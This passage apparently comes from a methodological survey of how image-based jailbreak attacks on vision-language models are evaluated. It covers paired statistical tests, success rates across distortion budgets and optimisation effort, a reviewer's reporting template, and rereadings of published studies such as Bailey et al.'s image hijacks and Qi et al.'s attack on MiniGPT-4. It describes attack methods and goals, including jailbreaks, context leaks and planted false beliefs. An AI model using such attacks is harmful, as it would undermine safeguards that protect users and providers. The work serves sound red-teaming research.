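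Suppose A alone succeeds on four requests and B alone on six. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these ten requests would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test with the mid-p adjustment, which Arawjo recommends, gives p = 0.55, so equally strong attacks would often produce a split at least this uneven. Even in the case most favourable to B, where it succeeds wherever A does and on two more requests, p = 0.25. So 90 against 92 successes isn't enough evidence that the attacks differ in strength, however their successes overlap.

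An interval for the difference is more informative than the test alone. The Bonett–Price interval, also on Arawjo's list, adds one request to each of the two counts before calculating. With the four-to-six split, it runs from B being 5 points worse to 9 points better. If the attacks kept differing on 10% of requests, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point lead would require about 2,000 requests.

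A paired test can also detect a difference that separate intervals miss. If A succeeds on 80 requests and B succeeds on those 80 and ten more, their intervals overlap, but the paired test gives p = 0.001. Papers should therefore publish the result for each request, because readers can't run a paired test from two percentages alone.

### Repeated responses and optimisation seeds

If each of 100 requests gets 20 responses, the 2,000 results are not independent. In the extreme case, an attack always succeeds on half of the requests and never on the rest. Treating the responses as independent then gives a confidence interval of about 50% ± 2 points, but it should be about ± 10 because there are only 100 requests.

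Researchers can avoid this mistake by resampling whole requests. They draw 100 requests at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the responses to each one under both attacks. They then recalculate the difference in ASR. After repeating both steps a few thousand times, they take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on games, resampled whole groups of related trials. The intervals for individual models widened by a median factor of 4.1.

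Bowyer et al. and Arawjo both found that resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow when samples are small, and Arawjo advises against it below 100 items. For grouped data, Bowyer et al. got accurate intervals only from a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between random seeds, which set the optimisation's starting point. This variation matters most for a universal perturbation, because one lucky image raises the score on every request. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the difference between two equally strong attacks run with one seed each has a standard deviation of about 7 points, however many requests the researcher uses. Averaging over five seeds per attack would reduce that to about 3 points. Researchers should report every seed's score, because choosing the best seed by its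 test score is another form of unequal tuning.

Comparing whole curves adds chances for a false finding. If two equally strong attacks are compared at eight budgets, using independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 34%. Results at neighbouring budgets are usually correlated, so the real figure is probably lower. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf correction for related comparisons like these, provided there are at least 30 items.

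## Comparing attacks on distortion and effort together

An attack's success depends on both its distortion and its effort. We can write it as S(ε, C), the share of requests on which the attack succeeds with a distortion of at most ε and an effort of at most C. Plotted against ε and C, S is a surface. A success-distortion curve is a slice through that surface at one value of C, and Ehghaghi and colleagues' risk-compute curve is a slice at one value of ε.

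Comparing attacks at a single iteration count can mislead, since an attack may look weak at small ε only because the researchers stopped it early. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested a white-box attack that tries to make LLaVA output one of six fixed sentences, with 25 images for each sentence. At ε = 2/255, the attack succeeded in 89 of the 150 cases after 500 iterations and in all of them after 10,000. At 4/255, it succeeded in all 150 after 500 iterations. Someone who ran only 500 iterations would have seen success rise from 59% to 100% between the two budgets and concluded that the attack needed more distortion, although running it longer at 2/255 also raised success to 100%.

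Something similar can happen with text. Boreiko and colleagues ran PRS on Llama-2-7B against two perplexity filters, one using their bigram table and the other using the target model's own perplexity. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but its median compute was 4.5 times as high with the second. Under a tight compute limit, the second filter could have looked like the better defence.

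More steps may not help if the attack minimises the wrong loss. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* compares attacks that try to make Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, see a different picture. As ε rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the success rate of the paper's own method rose from 38.2% to 72%, while that of an attack on the model's text output stayed near 24%. The text-output attack optimises the answer to one question, but the test also includes others, so its loss probably limits its success rate. Doubling the steps at the same ε would show whether effort limits it too.

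### An invented example with two budgets

Suppose researchers test attacks A and B at two distortion budgets and two levels of effort, where effort 10 uses ten times as much compute as effort 1. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Effort | ε | Attack A | Attack B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/255 | 20% | 35% | B by 15 points |
| 1 | 16/255 | 60% | 50% | A by 10 points |
| 10 | 4/255 | 55% | 40% | A by 15 points |
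| 10 | 16/255 | 70% | 75% | B by 5 points |

Changing either budget alone changes which attack leads. At effort 1, a success-distortion curve shows B ahead at the small distortion budget and A ahead at the large one. At effort 10, the order is reversed at both. At 4/255, raising effort from 1 to 10 adds 35 points to A's score and only 5 to B's, so stopping early lowers A's score much more.

The most misleading comparison is between opposite corners of the table. If the paper introducing B reports 75% at 16/255 with effort 10, and an older paper reports 20% for A at 4/255 with effort 1, B seems to lead by 55 points. At equal budgets, B leads by 15 points in one of those corners and by 5 in the other.

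The ranking of real attacks on image classifiers can also change as effort grows. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, PGD had a slight advantage at the start, because the paper's new ℓ∞ attack used its first few queries to find a starting point. After about 10 queries, the new attack was generally ahead. Pintor and colleagues also plotted distortion against queries. Their attack, FMN, generally found smaller changes with fewer queries than its rivals, but in two norms it improved more slowly than a rival on one handwritten-digit classifier.

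### Choosing a winner

One attack dominates another if it is at least as successful at every pair of distortion and effort budgets and more successful at one or more. An attack that dominates all the others ranks first for any attacker whose budgets fall within the tested range. Leads that could be due to chance shouldn't count for or against dominance.

If neither attack dominates, researchers can report the budgets at which each one leads. In the invented example, B leads when both budgets are small or both are large, and A leads when one is small and the other is large. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) allows this kind of comparison because it limits both the relative ℓ2 distortion and the number of queries, with five query budgets from 100 to 1,000.

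To name a single winner, researchers have to weight the cells, and the weights should come from a stated threat model. Suppose the attacker plants an image that other people may inspect and has plenty of computing power. Researchers might give 60% of the weight to 4/255 with effort 10, 20% to 16/255 with effort 10, and 10% to each of the other two cells. A then scores 55.0 and B scores 47.5. For an attacker with little computing power, they might give 60% to 4/255 with effort 1, 20% to 4/255 with effort 10, and 10% to each cell at 16/255. B then leads by 41.5 to 36.0. Equal weights give 51.3 for A and 50.0 for B, which hides leads of up to 15 points in individual cells. Researchers have to fix the weights before they see the results so that they can't choose weights that favor one method.

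### When a larger budget lowers the score

Like a success-distortion curve, S shouldn't fall as either budget grows, but measured scores sometimes fall. In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, the Perspective API flagged 42.2% of responses after 5,000 iterations, 49.7% after 30,000, and 35.2% after 40,000.

*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) presents an attack that makes a model write needlessly long answers. On one dataset, the average length rose from 197 words at ε = 2/255 to 373 at 8/255, but neither a larger distortion budget (ε) nor more iterations consistently strengthened the attack.

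*One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) comes close to plotting a whole surface, but for only one attack. The attack tries to make the VLM Florence-2 misidentify an object in four tasks at once, and the paper plots success against iterations with a separate line for each ε. Success sometimes fell at very high iteration counts, which the paper attributes to overfitting to some of the tasks.

Keeping the best checkpoint so far, chosen on validation requests, removes most of these dips.

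### Placing attacks that have no ε

Some attacks have a measurable distortion but no preset limit. JaiLIP, for example, minimises distortion and the attack loss together. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends judging unlimited attacks on classifiers by the distortion they need. Jailbreaks may fail even without a limit, so researchers need to report their success as well. They can measure the distortion of the finished image, set the rival attacks' limit ε to that value, and compare success rates at equal effort. Mia and Amini gave JaiLIP and the PGD attacks the same number of iterations, but ran PGD at round values of ε (16/255, 32/255 and 64/255) rather than at JaiLIP's measured distortion.

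A typographic attack has no ε, so it needs its own column showing its success rate at each level of effort. Drawing it as a flat line across every ε would wrongly suggest that it fits within an ε of 4/255.

A flat line along the effort axis can be correct. He and colleagues make the target model always choose its most likely next word, so repeating a prompt produces the same response, and an attack with eight fixed templates stops improving after eight calls. They draw the result for one CodeAttack template as a dashed line beside the other attacks' curves. On Llama-3.1-8B, that template succeeded on 62% of requests with a single call, and PAIR and Best-of-N were still below 62% after ten calls. If the model's responses to the same prompt vary, the line should rise with the number of calls.

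### A cheaper design

A full grid takes a lot of compute. With five distortion budgets and 10,000 steps for each, one attack takes 50,000 steps before any repeat runs. But the effort axis needs little extra optimisation, because a 10,000-step run can be measured at any earlier step. Scionis and colleagues recorded the distortion every 10 passes in runs of 1,000, so each minimum-norm run gave results for 100 levels of effort.

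A jailbreak study could proceed like this:

1. Run each attack for 1,000 steps at three widely spaced budgets, such as 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255. Score the images saved after 100 and 1,000 steps.
2. Continue to 10,000 steps at 4/255, where stopping early is most likely to matter, and at the budget that best fits the threat model.
3. Add more budgets only where the order of the attacks changes or the gap is small.

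The first two stages take 21,000 steps per attack, less than half as many as the full grid. Measuring from the saved images may underestimate attacks whose step sizes depend on the length of the run, because such an attack may still be taking large steps at step 1,000 of 10,000. A separate 1,000-step run at one budget would show how much this matters.

A short run is sometimes enough to show that a new attack is at least as good as an existing one. Suppose the existing attack has a curve at 10,000 steps, and the new attack matches or beats it at every ε after only 1,000. The new attack must then be at least as good at any effort from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, because its score can't fall with more steps and the existing attack's score can't be higher earlier than it is at 10,000. This adapts Scionis and colleagues' rule for rejecting defences early. A short run can't show that the new attack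 is worse, since an attack that is behind after 1,000 steps may still catch up.

The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the target. In *SPIRIT* (2025), an audio attack needed 600 to 800 steps to reach 80% success on a Qwen speech model and 400 to 700 on LLaMA Omni. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that most of the gain came in the first 10,000 steps, but success on Llama 4 Maverick kept rising after that, while success on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. A shared rule, such as stopping when doubling the steps raises success by less than two percentage points, is therefore safer than one step count for every model. Each attack should still have the same maximum number of steps.

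### Using published numbers

When researchers can't rerun the attacks, they can still rank two of them from published scores if one succeeds more often with a lower distortion limit and fewer steps. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of requests with a distortion limit of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, and attack B succeeds on 45% with a limit of 16/255 and 5,000 steps. The model, requests, judge and compute per step are the same. If a larger budget never lowers an attack's success rate, A would score at least 60% at B's budgets and B at most 45% at A's, so A leads at both settings and everywhere between them.

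If the attack with the higher score also had more distortion or more effort, the ranking is unknown.

Many papers vary ε and effort separately, which leaves most of the surface empty. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests an attack that makes commercial models describe a different picture. These are its average success rates on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

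| Iterations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | not tested | not tested | 29.0% | not tested |
| 100 | not tested | not tested | 48.7% | not tested |
| 300 | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 500 | not tested | not tested | 62.3% | not tested |

The paper concludes that 4/255 is too small for the attack, but it tested that ε with only 300 iterations. If raising ε or the number of iterations never lowers the success rate, the rate at 4/255 after 500 iterations could be anywhere from 4.0% to 62.3%. It is probably near the bottom of that range, since going from 300 to 500 iterations added only 2.3 points at 16/255. Still, *Robust CLIP* shows that extra steps can matter at a small ε even when they no longer matter at a larger one.

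The results show that distortion and effort can partly replace each other. The attack did about as well at 16/255 with 50 iterations as at 8/255 with 300.

### A reporting template

Reviewers can check a paper against this table. A paper with missing entries can still show that its attack works, but the gaps weaken any claim that it beats another attack.

| Item | What the paper should report | Warning sign |
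|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who controls the input, what access they have and what limits them | Budgets that don't fit the stated attacker |
| Target | Model version, system message, image processing and sampling settings | Different settings for different attacks |
| Requests | Source, number, and separate validation and held-out sets | Tuning on the requests used for scoring |
| Judge | Error rates for each attack and ε, checked against human labels | One automated score with no check |
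| Distortion | Norm, values of ε including 0, and the change measured in saved files | A single ε, or a different ε for each attack |
| Effort | Unit and levels, with preparation and tuning listed separately | Step counts without batch sizes |
| Attack type | Universal or per-request, starting images and number of seeds | Both types in one ranking |
| Results | Success rate and interval at each pair of budgets, with untested cells marked | Each attack's best score at its own budgets |
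| Enough effort | The gain from doubling the effort at the smallest ε | A claim that small changes fail, without this test |
| Baselines | Clean image, random noise, repeated sampling and a text attack | Fewer tries for the baselines |
| Rival attacks | New runs at each ε with equal tuning, and a check against published scores | Scores copied from papers with other budgets |
| Attacks without an ε | Success at each level of effort, in a separate column | A flat line across the distortion axis |
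| Ranking | Dominance, named regions or weights fixed in advance | "Stronger" with no budgets stated |
| Data | The result for each request and attack | Percentages only |

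## Two published image-jailbreak studies reread as curves

Bailey et al. and Qi et al. both attacked VLMs in 2023 at several values of ε, so readers can plot their results as curves. The 2024 conference versions of both papers have the same jailbreak success rates as the preprints. The models are long out of date, so the results are poor evidence about current ones, but they are still useful for seeing which conclusions depend on the choice of budget.

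### A jump between 2/255 and 4/255

Bailey and colleagues attacked a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, starting from a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. For each ε, they made one universal image, rounded it to whole pixel levels and tested it on 100 requests they had not used in the optimisation. They judged the responses by hand.

They also tried three other goals: making the model output one fixed sentence, making it leak the user's message, and making it answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

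| ε | Jailbreak | Fixed sentence | Context leak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original image) | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 76% | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 92% | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 90% | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 70% |
| Unconstrained | 64% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

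Most of the rise in jailbreak success comes between 2/255 and 4/255, where the success rate goes from 8% to 76%. The 95% intervals are 4% to 15% and 67% to 83%, so the choice of requests can't explain the jump. A run at 3/255 would have located the jump more precisely.

The scores at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 differ by at most two requests in 100, which is too few to tell them apart, no matter which requests succeeded at each budget. Each score also comes from a single image, which Bailey and colleagues chose from the saved checkpoints using only 25 validation requests, so the choice was partly luck.

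Bailey and colleagues conclude that their images raised jailbreak success under every constraint they tested, but the evidence is weak at budgets below the jump. At 2/255, the attack succeeded on 8 requests and the original image on 4. Even if the 8 include all of those 4, a paired test gives p = 0.06. At 1/255, the counts are 10 and 4, and p lies between 0.02 and 0.12, depending on how many requests the two sets share.

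The low scores at small ε may also reflect limited computing time, since each run was capped at 12 hours on one graphics card. For the fixed sentence, Bailey and colleagues got 0% at 2/255, whereas the 10,000-iteration attack in *Robust CLIP* succeeded every time at that ε on a later LLaVA model. *Robust CLIP* had an easier task, because it made a separate image for each case and accepted the sentence anywhere in the output. Bailey and colleagues needed one image that produced exactly that sentence in reply to 1,000 different instructions. Still, their 0% doesn't show that no such image exists within 2/255, and a longer run at that ε would have been a useful check.

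### Curves for the other goals

The success rates of the fixed-sentence and context-leak attacks jump at the same budget as the jailbreak's, but the false-belief attack doesn't reach 50% until between 32/255 and 64/255. A budget of 32/255 is therefore tight for the false-belief attack but generous for the others. The false-belief attack also used a different starting image and loss, so its goal may not explain the whole gap. Its test had only 20 questions, so its 5% success rate at 8/255 represents one answer.

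According to the abstract of the final paper, all four types of attack succeed more than 80% of the time and need only small changes to the image. For the false-belief attack, Bailey and colleagues have no single image that meets both claims. The unconstrained image succeeded 85% of the time, while the one limited to 32/255 reached 40%.

Context leaking falls from 80% at 4/255 to 73% at 8/255. With 1,000 test instructions, that gap is nearly four standard errors, so the sample of instructions doesn't explain it. The search at 8/255 must therefore have missed a better image.

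Tuning alone can change the score by about as much. When Bailey and colleagues repeated the context leak at 32/255 from five other photographs, the average was 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 96% for the Eiffel Tower. They attribute the difference mostly to having tuned the settings only for the Eiffel Tower.

The patch results show how much the type of limit matters. At ε = 4/255, the fixed sentence succeeded 94% of the time and the context leak 80%, so the ε results alone would suggest that the two goals are about equally hard. With a stationary patch covering 7% of the picture, the rates were 95% and 4%, and the leak needed a patch of about 13% to reach 79%. When the patch moved around, the leak reached only 36% even with about 80% of the picture covered, while the fixed sentence reached 99%. Bailey and colleagues ran no patch tests for jailbreaks.

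### The 32-token text baseline

For comparison, Bailey and colleagues ran the text attack GCG with 32 added tokens. It scored 82% on jailbreaks, 13.5% on the fixed sentence and 0% on the context leak. They conclude that text attacks do worse than image attacks at 8/255 and above on all three goals.

For jailbreaks the margin is modest. GCG's 82% is below the 92% at 8/255 but above the 76% at 4/255, and well above the 64% for the unconstrained image. If both attacks faced the same 100 requests, the ten-point gap at 8/255 gives a p-value between 0.001 and 0.05, depending on how much their successes overlap. The image attack's lead at 8/255 is therefore probably real for this image and this text, but it may not come from using an image.

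The two attacks were matched on length, which doesn't measure effort, and even that match is doubtful. LLaVA's encoder cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and *Robust CLIP* notes that LLaVA uses all of the encoder's output tokens. A picture 224 pixels wide, the size the patch percentages imply, would make 256 tokens, eight times as many as GCG had.

The search effort was probably unequal too. The image runs had a limit of 12 hours, while the GCG score is the best from a sweep over settings. The ten-point lead could come from a longer input or a larger search.

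The fixed-sentence result depends on the scoring rule. Bailey and colleagues required an exact match, but most of GCG's outputs contained the sentence followed by a few wrong tokens. Under the rule in *Robust CLIP*, GCG would have scored over 50% instead of 13.5%. Its failure on the context leak is more convincing, because those outputs averaged 94 edits from the target, compared with 12 for the fixed sentence.

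### Larger budgets on MiniGPT-4

Qi and colleagues attacked the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 with universal images. They started from a picture of a panda for the limited attacks and from random noise for the unconstrained one. They paired each image with 40 harmful requests, generated ten responses per request and judged them by hand. The X-risk requests among them concern malice towards humanity.

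| Attack | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence | X-risk | All 40 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 13 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 40 |
| None (original image) | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Image, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| Image, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Image, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 78.8% |
| Image, unconstrained | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82.3% |
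| Text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% |

The category sizes are worked out from the percentages (73.3%, for example, is 22 of 30 responses), and the last column follows from them.

The claim that the images greatly increase harmful responses clearly holds. Success over all 40 requests rises at every step, and more than half of the gain comes by 16/255, the smallest ε in the study. The results therefore don't show at what ε the attack on MiniGPT-4 begins to work. Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak curve was already flat at 16/255.

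Two columns fall between 32/255 and 64/255: violence from 87.3% to 81.3%, and X-risk from 73.3% to 53.3%. The X-risk drop amounts to six responses across three requests, which would mean little alone. But the extended version of the paper tests the images on 1,000 more prompts with three automated judges, and scores were lower at 64/255 than at 32/255 on all three. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, flagged 9.4% of responses with the original image, and 20.8%, 24.7% and 20.7% at the three budgets, from smallest to largest. The 64/255 image was therefore probably less effective on requests of this kind, which would mean that this search also failed to find the best image its budget allowed.

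*Robust CLIP* reran the attack on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and found no overall dip. The attack succeeded on 12 of 40 requests with unaltered images, then on 24, 28 and 36 at the same three budgets. With an image encoder trained to resist small changes, the counts were 13, 15, 16 and 23, so most of the rise came after 32/255. The encoder can therefore affect where the curve is steepest.

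Qi and colleagues also measured toxicity on three models, using 1,225 prompts meant to provoke toxic text. These are the shares of responses that the Perspective API flagged:

| Model | Original image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 61.3% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA | 9.2% | 30.3% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 50.6% |

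On MiniGPT-4, the rate is now higher at 64/255 than at 32/255, the opposite of the result on the 1,000 other prompts. The three curves also level off at different budgets: InstructBLIP is already flat at 16/255, LLaVA rises until 32/255, and MiniGPT-4 rises until 64/255. As a result, InstructBLIP looks easier to attack than MiniGPT-4 at 16/255 and harder at 64/255. The conclusion that even the more strongly safety-trained LLaVA is vulnerable holds at every budget tested, since its rate more than triples at the smallest.

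### Was the text attack weaker?

Qi and colleagues gave their text attack 32 tokens, the number MiniGPT-4 uses to represent an image, and the same loss as the image attack. They conclude that the text attack is weaker than the image attacks. It also used 12 times as much compute, which seems to strengthen their case.

Over all 40 requests, the text attack scored 45.5% and the 16/255 image scored 67.0%. Almost all of this gap comes from the violence category, where the text attack scored 24.0%, less than half the rate for the unaltered panda. On the other 25 requests, the text attack scored 58% and the image scored 59%.

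The panda image may be the wrong baseline for the text attack, which replaces the image with its own tokens. Without an image, MiniGPT-4 is the same as Vicuna, the language model inside it, and Vicuna may refuse violent requests more often alone than with the panda image. A better baseline would be the requests with no image, or with 32 random tokens.

On disinformation, the text attack's rate is 68.9%, between the image attack's 58.9% at 16/255 and 74.4% at 32/255. Each rate comes from 90 responses to nine requests. Even if all 90 responses were independent, the text attack's ten-point lead over the 16/255 image attack would be only 1.4 standard errors, so it doesn't show that text was better.

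On the much larger toxicity test, the text attack scored 54.8%, compared with 53.6% for the image at 16/255 and 59.4% at 32/255. Under Detoxify, the second judge, text scored 49.2% and the images scored 46.4% and 51.3%, respectively. Text was roughly level with the smallest image budget and behind the larger ones.

The conclusion therefore holds for images at 32/255 and above. At 16/255 it depends on the violence category. Users who control the whole input have no reason to stop at 16/255, so for them the image attack was stronger than the text attack. But the text attack used an optimiser from 2020, and Qi and colleagues warn that better text optimisation could narrow the gap.

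They also compared how far each attack lowered the loss. The text attack lowered it less than even the 16/255 image did, but matched that image on toxicity, so ranking the attacks by loss would have been misleading.

The number of possible inputs also doesn't determine which attack is stronger. By their estimate, there are about 10^128 possible texts of 32 tokens and about 10^362,507 possible images of 224 × 224 pixels. Limiting the change in each pixel value to 1/255 still leaves up to about 10^71,820 images, but Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak succeeded only 10% of the time under that limit.

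### Transfer at the best of four budgets

The main transfer table has only the best of four budgets for each pair of models, but the appendix to the extended version gives them all, again as shares of responses flagged for toxicity:

| Image made on → tested on | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 50.7% |
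| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 49.5% | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 46.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that transfer consistently increases toxicity. That is true of the best result in each row, but 7 of the 24 results are below the rate with no attack. For transfer from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4, the main table shows a gain of 10 points, but the average over the four budgets is slightly below the rate with no attack. The best budget also varies between rows, so an attacker who couldn't test images on the target wouldn't know which image to send.

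The conclusion holds best for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use Vicuna. Toxicity rose at all four budgets in both transfer directions, though the gain from InstructBLIP to MiniGPT-4 at 16/255 was small compared with its variation between runs.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, a later study, tested more than 40 open VLMs and found that optimised images rarely jailbroke models they weren't made for, even ones built on the same language model. The exceptions were nearly identical models, such as two training checkpoints of the same VLM. The paper describes Qi and colleagues' result as a rise in toxicity that falls short of full jailbreak transfer.

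Bailey and colleagues reported that their fixed-sentence images never worked when moved between LLaVA and another VLM, BLIP-2. One image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

### Why the two studies don't rank each other

At a budget of 16/255, Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak succeeded 92% of the time and Qi and colleagues' attack 67%, but the studies differed in most other ways. They used different models and requests, and their success rates with the original images were 4% and 40%. Bailey and colleagues also optimised their image on requests from the same benchmark as their test requests. Qi and colleagues used a small set of hateful sentences and then tested on requests for other kinds of harm, which is a harder task.

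Even the results on LLaVA aren't comparable. Both teams used a version built on Llama 2 13B Chat, but Qi and colleagues left the language model unchanged to preserve its safety training. Bailey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had undone some of that training in the version they used. Ranking the two methods would require running both again on one model, with the same requests and judge, at several budgets below 16/255.

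## How far multimodal jailbreak research meets these standards

The table below covers a small, hand-picked sample of seven image-attack studies. Two are the 2023 studies reread as curves in the previous section. Four are 2025 attack papers on pixel noise, joint changes to image and text, and black-box search. The seventh, by Li and colleagues, came from a search for papers that vary ε, so it was likely to do better than most on that point.

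Two of the 2025 attacks use gradients. *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains small networks to predict how often an input will succeed, then alters the image to raise that prediction. The attack is called JPA, or MJPA when it also rewrites the text. *JailBound* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters the image and adds 20 tokens of text at the same time.

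The other two, *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025), need only the target model's responses. Both use other AI models to write and revise images and text until the target complies or the attempts run out.

| Attack | Threat model | Several ε | Unconstrained point | Minimum distances | Matched effort | Repeated-sampling baseline | Uncertainty |
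|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Hijacks (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| JPA (2025) | Yes | Own attack only | No | No | No | No | No |
| JailBound (2025) | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| PolyJailbreak (2025) | Yes | No natural ε | No natural ε | No natural ε | Partly | No | No |
| JPRO (2025) | Yes | No natural ε | No natural ε | No natural ε | No | No | No |
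| Seeing No Evil (2026) | Partly | Own attack only | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Only the two oldest studies include an unconstrained point. No study in the table measures minimum distances in pixels. Song and colleagues measure each input's distance from a boundary between safe and unsafe requests, but in the model's internal states, so it can't be placed on an ε axis. No study includes a repeated-sampling baseline, although "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" compared its attack with plain resampling in 2024.

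The black-box papers describe their attackers most fully. Wang and colleagues, for example, rule out multi-turn conversations but allow any number of separate queries. JailBound and *Seeing No Evil* are marked "partly" because they state the attacker's access and ε but not who the attacker is or why the change has to be small.

### Pixel-noise attacks at unequal budgets

Xu and colleagues compared attacks on MiniGPT-4 that had very different budgets:

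| Attack | What it changes | ε | Steps | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 51.5% |
| Qi and colleagues' attack | Image | 255/255 | 5,000 | 63.4% |
| JPA | Image | 16/255 | 1,000 | 79.9% |
| BAP | Image and text | 32/255 | 3,000 | 71.1% |
| MJPA | Image and text | 16/255 | 1,000, plus three rewrites | 87.4% |

This mismatch puts the new attack, JPA, at a disadvantage, since it had the smallest ε and the fewest steps. JPA also reached 72.6% at 4/255 and 76.1% at 8/255, so even at a 64th of Qi and colleagues' limit it was nine points ahead of their attack. If a larger budget never lowers an attack's success rate, their method could not match JPA at any ε from 4/255 upwards. An unconstrained search can fail, as it did for Bailey and colleagues, but on this model Qi and colleagues got their best results on harmful requests with an unconstrained image. JPA's lead over their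 attack is therefore one of the more reliable results in the sample. Rerunning the older attack at 16/255 would settle the comparison.

The claim that JPA is much more efficient is weaker. Each step took 3.05 seconds, compared with 4.67 for the older attack, so 1,000 steps of JPA take about 51 minutes and 5,000 steps of the older attack take about 6.5 hours. But JPA also needs trained prediction networks, and generating the responses to train them took about four hours on eight graphics cards, or 32 card-hours. If each optimisation run used one card, JPA saves 5.6 card-hours per image and makes up for those 32 card-hours only with the sixth image, though an attacker with a universal image may need only that one.

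Xu and colleagues also compare MJPA with FigStep, the typographic attack. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 26.1% with no attack, 37.9% with FigStep and 70.0% with MJPA. MJPA rewrites the request as well as altering the image, so the 32-point gap can't be credited to the noise. A smaller but more useful test added JPA's noise to finished FigStep images, which raised the success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 61.6% to 81.2%. The FigStep image is the starting point at ε = 0 and the noise has its own limit, so there is no need to convert the lettering into pixel distance.

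*Agent Smith* had already handled unlike limits sensibly in 2024, by giving separate results for pixel noise and borders.

### A curve with a dip

Li and colleagues tested their own attack on LLaVA-1.5 at seven values of ε. These are the averages over four sets of harmful requests:

| ε (in 255ths) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 57.3% | 59.0% | 62.8% | 72.9% | 64.9% | 67.1% | 81.9% |

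The success rate falls by eight points when the perturbation budget rises from 16/255 to 20/255. On AdvBench, the largest set with 520 requests, it falls from 72.5% to 63.7%. That drop is about three standard errors, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it. The search at 20/255 probably missed a better image.

Much of the 15-point rise from 24/255 to 32/255, which they describe as a possible phase transition, could be chance. Three of their tests include what appears to be the same default attack at 32/255, and its scores are 72.7%, 80.9% and 81.9%, so runs of the same attack may differ by nine points. Several seeds at each ε would have shown whether there is a jump at all.

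The comparison with Qi and colleagues' method is better controlled, because both attacks got 2,000 steps in the main tests. At 16/255, the new attack led 72.9% to 57.9%. At 32/255, it scored 80.9%, against 60.4% for a version without its two new loss terms. Both gaps are larger than the nine-point spread between runs, so the ranking probably holds on this model at those budgets.

The evidence that the new attack leads at 8/255 is weaker. The abstract gives 59.0% for the new attack and 45.7% for standard methods, but the detailed results list 45.7% as the new attack's score on one of the four request sets.

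One of their comparisons across budgets is sound. On Qwen-VL, another open VLM, their new attack reached 66.5% at 16/255 on the StrongREJECT requests, and the older attack reached 55.6% at 32/255. Since the new attack did better with half the distortion, the unequal budgets can't explain its lead.

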